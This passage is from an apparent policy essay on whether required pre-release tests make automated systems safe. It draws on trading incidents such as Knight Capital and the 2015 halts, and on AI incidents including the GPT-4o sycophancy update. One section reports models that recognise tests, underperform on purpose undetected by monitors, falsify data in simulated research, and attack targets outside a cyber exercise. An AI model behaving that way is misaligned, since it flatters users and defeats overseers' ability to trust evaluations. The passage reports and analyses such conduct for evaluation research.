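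But limits work only on things that can be counted, which restricts their use for AI. The medical chatbot that confuses two drugs sends an answer of normal length at a normal rate, so no throttle would block it. Even the supermarket's purchasing agent would not have been stopped by a message limit, because 250 orders a second was its usual rate. Only a cap on crates, based on what the shops normally sell, would have stopped it. Someone must also have the power to impose the limit. Every order on an exchange passes through that exchange's computers, but AI agents act through thousands of websites and programs. A developer can throttle a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has downloaded.

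### The halts of 24 August 2015

Limits can also fail, or interact badly with one another. On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply at the opening after turmoil in Asian markets. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, which covers a research note by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. By comparison, an average day in 2025 had 43. Of the 1,278 halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of stocks and trade on an exchange themselves. The other 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

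Halts are a particular problem for these funds. If a fund's price drops below the value of its stocks, dealers normally buy the fund and sell the stocks until the two match. To do this they need to know what the stocks are worth, which was hard that morning because many stocks had not yet opened and others kept halting. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds. Ninety of them halted, including 50 that halted more than four times and one that halted 11 times. The paper also compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two never halted, and the gap between their buying and selling prices grew to about six times its usual width. The third halted twice, and between the halts its gap grew to more than 250 times the usual width.

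The rules for restarting trading made this worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, allowed a fund's price to move only a little at each reopening. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC staff concluded that this limit slowed the recovery and may have caused further halts. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges did not have to coordinate how they reopened a stock. The price bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and the Security Traders Association (2019) argued that their tightening at 9:45 obstructed pricing just as the market was recovering.

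The market-wide breaker had the opposite problem and never went off. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, past the 7% trigger, but the official index fell only 5.2%. The SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, gives the likely reason. The index used prices from each stock's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. Leveson describes this kind of accident, in which a control relies on inaccurate information about the system. It is unclear whether a market-wide pause would have helped, since the fund had already recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

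The halts caused only part of the episode and were themselves partly a symptom. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by the SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, traces them to a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. Late openings do not fully explain the episode, because a large fund that held Nasdaq stocks also plunged although those stocks had opened on time. But the reopening rules, which regulators had approved to calm the market, turned some single halts into long series of them.

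### Repairs to the limits

Defenders of limits can reply that the exchanges fixed the rules after the episode. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes the changes. Since November 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a halted stock until its home exchange has held an auction to find a price. If the auction fails, the home exchange extends it and gradually widens the range of permitted prices. An earlier amendment had corrected how the bands were calculated for stocks that opened without a trade, and the number of pauses then dropped significantly. The SEC also found that more than 90% of countdowns ended within five seconds, so the bands usually held without stopping trading.

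The same order made the system permanent and removed the double-width bands at the opening. This was a gamble, because bands that are too narrow stop the market from finding the right price, while bands that are too wide let through trades at absurd prices. When the exchanges applied the narrower bands to past data, countdowns and pauses at the opening quadrupled for stocks and tripled for exchange-traded products. The exchanges expected traders to prevent this by adjusting their quotes, and the SEC accepted that nobody could practically analyse that adjustment before the change took effect. Designers of limits face the same difficulty as testers, because past data do not show how people will react to a new rule.

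The narrower bands came into force on 24 February 2020, just as the pandemic reached the markets. Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, studied the first four months of that year. After a halt, the price moved back towards its earlier level in 76% of cases for the larger stocks and funds and 79% for the rest. Moise concludes that most halts came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, the problem the five-minute pause was meant to address, and not from real news. Trading also cost more in securities that halted than in those that only touched a band. This suggests that halts may raise trading costs, but the securities that halted were probably in worse trouble to begin with. A defender of halts could also argue that nobody should have to sell at a price that is about to recover.

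US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, according to a document filed with the SEC. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports the common criticism that knowing the trigger in advance can make nervous investors sell before the market closes. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within days, after it closed the market twice. The US halts may have slowed the fall, but Fortune found no miraculous recovery.

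The committee of exchanges found no need to recalibrate the bands after 2025, though it was judging its own system. Its confidence rests on more than a decade of adjustments, most of them made after something had gone wrong. Limits therefore need testing too. ESMA requires firms to test their pre-trade controls before using them, after a major change to the program that governs them, and after any event that suggests they are not working. It reviewed these controls after a mistaken Citigroup order set off the 2022 crash in Nordic shares, and found that most firms had them but that their practices varied and were not always robust.

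### Regulation AT and the case for flexible rules

The argument against detailed rules was made most fully at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. In November 2015, its members unanimously proposed *Regulation Automated Trading*, or Regulation AT (CFTC, 2015). The proposal included standards for developing, testing and monitoring trading programs, and required pre-trade controls at three levels: the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades and the exchange. A revised version in 2016 reduced the three levels to two.

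According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), industry critics called the rules too prescriptive, the layers of controls redundant and the costs out of proportion to the benefits. They also opposed making more trading firms register, and objected most strongly to letting the agency demand a firm's source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two.

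The CFTC replaced Reg AT with three "risk principles" for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The exchange can largely decide how to do the first two, provided that its rules and controls are objectively reasonable. The CFTC based the proposed principles on extensive discussions with the industry, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report from FIA, the futures trade association whose members took part in the discussions.

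The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. He added that exchanges understand their own risks better than the regulator does. Commissioner Brian Quintenz thought that exchanges and firms already had good reasons to prevent disruptions. In terms of the earlier calculation, he was claiming that they bear a large share *s* of the loss. This is plausible for an exchange, which loses business if its market breaks down, but less so for a trading firm whose program disrupts everyone else.

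Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented because he could not see what the principles changed. The CFTC believed exchanges were already dealing with most of the risks. Vague terms could also give the agency a "blank check" to punish an exchange after a failure that no rule had identified in advance. To argue for firmer rules, he cited autumn 2019, when message traffic in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought a compulsory message limit could have prevented the surge. Tarbert's supporters could answer that the exchange had solved the problem without a federal rule, though only after the surge had occurred.

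In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, Behnam (2020) also objected to the timing of the CFTC's decision to drop Regulation AT. Two months earlier, on 20 April 2020, the price of a US oil future had fallen below zero for the first time, dropping more than $39 in 20 minutes and setting off the exchange's circuit breakers. Behnam complained that the CFTC acted before its staff could study how such controls had performed. Such a study would have been better evidence than anything either side put forward.

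Commissioner Dan Berkovitz took a position between the two camps. A CFTC rule already required exchanges, in general terms, to control the risk of disruption. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) argued that if the agency now needed to clarify that rule, general terms had not been enough. He voted against withdrawing Regulation AT but supported the final principles that December, partly because they required exchanges to write rules for the firms that trade on them. Berkovitz (2020) warned in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* against reading this vote as a general preference for principles over prescriptive rules.

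Regulation AT is weaker evidence against required tests than its opponents' language suggests. The rules that Tarbert feared would become outdated were run-time limits, and the strongest objections concerned registration and source code. Tarbert named testing among the rules that an exchange might reasonably impose on traders. A prescribed test also doesn't have to become outdated. The European stress test is tied to a firm's recent peak volume, so it becomes harder as trading grows.

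The worry about false assurance is largely separate and does not appear in the CFTC's summary of the objections, but it is logically sound. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing an interaction fault, and a required test would detect such a fault only 5% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a fault is still about 9.5%. A manager who relaxes the limits because the system passed has made matters worse. The dispute over Regulation AT produced no evidence on whether managers do this.

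### The same arguments about AI bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill that preceded the state's present AI law, for similar reasons in September 2024. He warned in his veto message that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that safety depends on context. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left the developers of very powerful systems without binding restrictions.

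SB 1047 was more flexible than the word "prescriptive" implies, since it let each developer choose its own testing procedure. It also required a kill function, meaning that developers had to be able to shut a model down completely. The veto therefore blocked a required limit along with the required tests. The rigid part of the bill was its threshold, based on computing power and the cost of training. Such a threshold can become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power.

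Cost matters mostly for small companies. A $2 million test costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.4% of that revenue, and a company with $10 million 20%. The state laws now in force largely avoid this problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Protecting secrets is harder. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the government demand code and model weights, which resembles the demand for source code that caused so much trouble for Regulation AT. An evaluator who can't see inside a system learns less about it, but a government that holds copies of the most valuable models becomes a target for thieves.

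The case for flexible rules depends on supervision. Tarbert himself said that principles would be "toothless" if the regulator could not monitor and enforce them. He said they could work for exchanges because exchanges deal with the CFTC constantly. The agency inspects exchanges, reviews their rule changes and can revoke their licences. Like exchanges, AI developers know their own systems better than any regulator does. But apart from the Illinois audit, the state AI laws do not set up comparable routine inspections.

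## Does the system that runs match the one that was tested?

Supporters and critics of required tests disagree first about whether a pass is good evidence about the system that later runs. A firm tests one version of its software, with particular settings on particular machines. It then installs the software elsewhere, connects it to other programs and keeps changing it. By the time customers use the system, the version that passed may no longer be in use.

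### Knight Capital, step by step

The details of the Knight Capital case only partly support the argument for testing, though supporters often cite it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight last used Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code. This disabled the count in Power Peg, and Knight did not retest the function.

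In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a marker that tells the router which code to run. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers a few at a time, but a technician missed one. The flag then started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

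On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

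In one attempt to fix the problem, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

According to the SEC, a retest in 2005, a check by a second technician or a response to the e-mails could have prevented the failure. The other judgements in this table are inferences from the SEC's account.

| Step | Would a test before release have helped? | Would a check at installation have helped? | Would a run-time limit have helped? |
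|---|---|---|---|
| Knight moves the counting step (2005) | Yes, a retest of Power Peg | No | No |
| New code reuses the old flag (July 2012) | Only a test with old and new servers running together | Yes, a search for leftover code | No |
| One server misses the new code | No, the new code worked | Yes, a second technician | No |
| Staff ignore 97 e-mails | No | Yes, if the e-mails had counted as alerts | No |
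| Router repeats orders (1 August) | No | Too late | Yes, it could have stopped the router early |
| Engineers remove the working code | Perhaps a rehearsal of the removal | Too late | Yes, if it had already stopped the router |

The new code was not at fault. It handled the orders correctly on seven servers, so it would probably have passed even the most thorough testing before release. The staged installation did not reveal the fault either, presumably because the exchange's program had not started and no live orders carried the flag. Testing a single program would have exposed the fault only if Knight had tested code it had stopped using two years earlier.

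The fault could appear even at low volume. One trial order through each of the eight servers, sent to a simulated exchange on the evening of 31 July, should have been enough to reveal it. Speed only made the fault more expensive. Knight's case therefore supports testing the system as installed, and is only weak evidence that tests cannot find such faults.

The Knight case is a strong argument for limits, though Knight already had several. A price cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, so its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router in about a second. Instead,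 Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when volume was high.

US rules had required brokers to have automatic blocks of this kind since 2011. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under those rules. Knight had reviewed its controls before the rules took effect and concluded that it complied, but it had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A rule requiring limits therefore does not guarantee that a firm has effective ones, and the same is true of rules requiring tests.

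### When a change calls for a new test

A rule that obliged Knight to retest in 2005 would have needed to define which changes count. European trading rules require a new test after every material change, and ESMA explained the term in its 2026 briefing. It covers any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Firms must approve, record and timestamp each one. ESMA recommends that they consider retesting after changes to:

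- the rules by which the algorithm chooses price, timing or quantity
- the way it places, slices or routes orders
- the markets or products in which it trades
- its risk controls, including the settings of the kill function
- outside suppliers, data feeds and trading systems
- machine-learning components, including any retraining

Reusing the flag in 2012 would clearly have counted under ESMA's definition. The 2005 change is harder to classify, because Knight moved the counting step to use it in another application and did not plan to run Power Peg again. A firm listing its active algorithms would have left Power Peg out. The definition works only if the firm has correctly identified everything its servers can run.

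ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests whenever an update changes the typical order size by more than 10%. If weekly recalibration raises the size by 1% each time, no update triggers a test, but after a year the orders are 68% larger. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it tested, it would retest after ten weeks.

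ESMA repeats the warning in its advice on AI. Trading algorithms that use AI do not currently count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so for now the duty to retest them comes mainly from the trading rules. ESMA's list is more specific than the American state AI laws, which leave each developer to describe how it recognises a substantially modified model. But the briefing is not binding, and a definition that covers anything that "may" alter behaviour could include almost every edit, so firms still have to decide which edits require retesting.

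The item on suppliers may be the hardest to meet. A trading firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys, so it needs to know when the supplier changes them, but the supplier may consider a change too minor to announce.

### When the model stays the same

Changes to the system around an AI model can greatly affect its behaviour, even when the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested the model, includes results for several models on office tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of cases on its own, but in 8.0% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. Each figure applies only to the configuration tested. Developers can also test the wrong configuration by mistake. OpenAI corrected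 Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of problems in the systems around its models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers the infrastructure that runs the Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers products built on those models, chiefly Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code.

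| Cause | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (30 days) | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's chips | 25 August to 2 September 2025 (8 days) | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code |
| Hidden fault in the compiler, which translates programs into chip instructions | 26 August to 12 September 2025 (17 days) | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |
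| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 (34 days) | Users found it less intelligent |
| Claude Code deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April 2026 (15 days) | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 (4 days) | Poorer code |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations were too insensitive to detect the worse answers, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Encountering the fault did not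 require a large sample, since even in the first week, 500 prompts sent through the public service would have reached the wrong servers about four times on average.

Like Power Peg, the compiler fault was an old defect that did no harm until a change elsewhere exposed it. A workaround Anthropic installed in December 2024 happened to mask the defect. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The defect then appeared only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Batch size usually depends on how many requests arrive at once, so a test that sends prompts one by one could miss such a fault.

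Anthropic runs its models on three families of chips, and InfoQ notes that every change to the infrastructure needs checking on all of them, in every configuration. Three kinds of chip, five models, two input lengths and ten batch sizes already make 300 combinations. Mike Hearn, a commentator quoted in the article, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single parts of a program. That criticism seems fair, but the fault that deleted Claude's reasoning in 2026 was missed by unit tests, tests of the whole product, reviews by people and by software, and Anthropic's own staff when they used it.

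The fault got through testing because it arose only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and because two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Many employees, who were best placed to notice it, were also using a version of Claude Code built for trying out new features, not the one customers used.

In both years, customers noticed the faults first. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its service-status page, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate them. Diagnosis was slow because the faults overlapped and produced contradictory complaints. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. These rules protect users, so a developer cannot simply drop them to speed up repairs.

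After the 2025 faults, Anthropic made its evaluations more sensitive and began running them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate word-selection method that had caused the third fault. In 2026, it promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

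The later faults arose in a different layer of the system, so they do not show that the first remedies failed, but they do suggest that fixing one layer is not enough. The SEC found the same at Knight. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, a Knight trading desk kept using artificial data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

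### An update that passed the wrong tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Users received the same model that OpenAI had tested, but the tests had not measured this sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

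Before launch, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results.

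The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, adds that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

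The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was faster than all but one of those in Anthropic's two accounts, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

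A testing requirement might not have helped. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it proactively, so a rule that let the company decide what counts as a material change might not have required a test. A fixed pass mark could even have strengthened the case for launching, because the model did well on quantitative tests and badly only in the opinion of a few experts. Supporters of required tests can reply that the lack of a sycophancy test was avoidable. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk. A rule requiring a test for each published principle would have covered it.

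OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said that concerns about a model's behaviour can now block a launch, even when they rest on judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. These changes mostly improve what the company measures and who can object, so they would have helped little with Anthropic's routing fault, which mainly required testing the live service.

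### Models that recognise a test

All these cases assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, which is becoming less justified for AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. They also describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

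Developers usually tell whether a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic did not think this undermined its judgement that the model was safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

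Rates have since varied widely. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. In the OpenAI system card, Apollo gives a rate of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 with the same allowance for reasoning. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% with the maximum allowance. The two figures for GPT-5.5 show how much the result depends on the version, the scenarios and the settings.

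Apollo pointed out that a low rate is also ambiguous, because the model may be less aware of the test or may just write less about it. The second possibility is a concern with Astra, whose written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Astra could also deliberately underperform on a test, when OpenAI told it to, without the monitors detecting it.

The distortion that recognition causes depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If recognition is unrelated to temptation, the tests will show a rate of (1 − *a*)*m*. A model that recognised half its tests would then misbehave twice as often as the tests suggested, and testers could correct for this if they knew *a*. But if the model recognises exactly those scenarios that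 offer a chance to cheat, the tests could show no misbehaviour, even if *a* is small. This is a practical worry because Sonnet 4.5 tends to notice strange scenarios, and testers often need unusual situations to tempt a model.

In Apollo's main result for Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was well aligned, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was only three days.

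A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, which it had built after the accident of July 2026, and made internet access look as if it had been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were not real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the actual internet. AISI was not reassured, however, because other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

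More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and replays of real conversations seem to contain fewer signs that they are tests. But a simulation of a dangerous task must stay partly artificial, because no responsible tester would put a real person in harm's way. OpenAI recommends treating a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions appeared in its training data. A regulator that accepted this advice would have to examine the model's reasoning before relying on a pass.

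Passing a test is generally good evidence of how a system will behave later only if three conditions hold. The installed system must match the tested one in every respect that affects the result, the test must measure the behaviour that matters, and the system must not behave differently because it is being tested. Firms can check the first condition fairly easily, by comparing the installed system with the one that passed and by repeating tests on the live service. Deciding what to measure takes judgement, and there is no reliable way yet to rule out that a model has detected a test. A law that requires only a test before release does not ensure that any of these conditions is met.

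## Can a small test reveal a rare failure?

Even a realistic test of the right system can miss a failure if it includes too few cases. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a translation service drops the word "not" at random in a share *p* of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that all *n* answers in a test are free of the error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), where *np* is the average number of errors in the test. A test long enough to contain one error on average has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and a test three times as long has a 95% chance.

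The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate *p* when testers see no errors in *n* answers. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If they see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

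Suppose the service drops a "not" once in a million answers. A test of 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of catching the error. If the test finds none, the developer can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow almost 300,000 mistakes a day in a service that gives a billion answers a day. At the true rate, the service will make about 1,000 mistakes a day, the first about a minute and a half after launch on average.

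| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 cases reveal it | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1% | 30 million | 100 |

These figures assume that every case is an independent, random draw from real use and that every failure is noticed. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes 100 slight variations of each, the 10,000 results may provide little more evidence than 100 would. If the people or programs checking the answers notice only half of the errors, the test needs twice as many cases.

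A clean test record is also a poor guide to how long a system will keep working without a failure. If testers start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next *m* trials will be clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A system that has handled *n* cases without failing therefore has about an even chance of handling another *n*. After a clean test of 10,000 cases, the chance of no failures on a first day with a billion uses is about 1 in 100,000. Engineers usually have evidence from outside the test, such as the program's simplicity or a proof that part of it is correct, and this can justify more confidence.

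### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

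In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a requirement. They used a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. One copy of software that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce this to 114 years.

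Testing for rare failures still takes too long when programmers fix faults as they find them. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment with six programs, fitted a trend to the fall in each program's failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the target failure rate. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

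Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers remove them first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

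*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this, and the manufacturer would presumably keep changing the software meanwhile. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could do the equivalent test for injuries in about two months. However, that test would not show whether few injuries also mean few deaths.

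AI developers have one testing advantage over aircraft makers. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested on them quickly. If a system takes one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their target would take only about 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight controls take about ten inputs a second. But a chatbot's requirement can be set per answer instead of per hour, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three million test answers give a 95% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million error, and that is only 0.3% of a day's traffic for a service that gives a billion answers a day.

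Somebody still has to judge the answers. Suppose an automatic grader catches every real error but also wrongly flags one correct answer in 10,000. If one answer in a million contains a real error, a test of three million answers will produce about three real errors and 300 false alarms, which a few people could read in a day. A one-in-a-billion error would need a test of three billion answers, which would produce about 300,000 false alarms along with the three real errors. Grading quality is therefore likely to limit AI testing more than the time it takes to generate answers.

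### The flight plan that stopped a system

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for most of the UK's airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, reported no safety incidents as a result.

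The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with the international rules. Eurocontrol, a European agency, added extra waypoints (named positions along the route) and passed the plan to NATS. The software at NATS had to identify which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It found the point of entry and searched for the point of exit, accepting only waypoints that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL also appeared in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

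According to this result, the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated that as a critical error and shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. A backup system took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could then enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 the system typically handled in a busy hour. Automatic processing did not resume for almost six hours, partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again whenever engineers reconnected it.

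The NATS system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this failure. NATS lists six conditions behind it, including two waypoints with the same name on opposite sides of UK airspace, and says the software would have processed the plan normally if any one had been absent. If the fault arises about once in 15 million plans, a test with a million randomly chosen plans would have had only a 6% chance of revealing it. NATS had tested the system with large volumes of past and invented plans and argued that nobody could test every combination.

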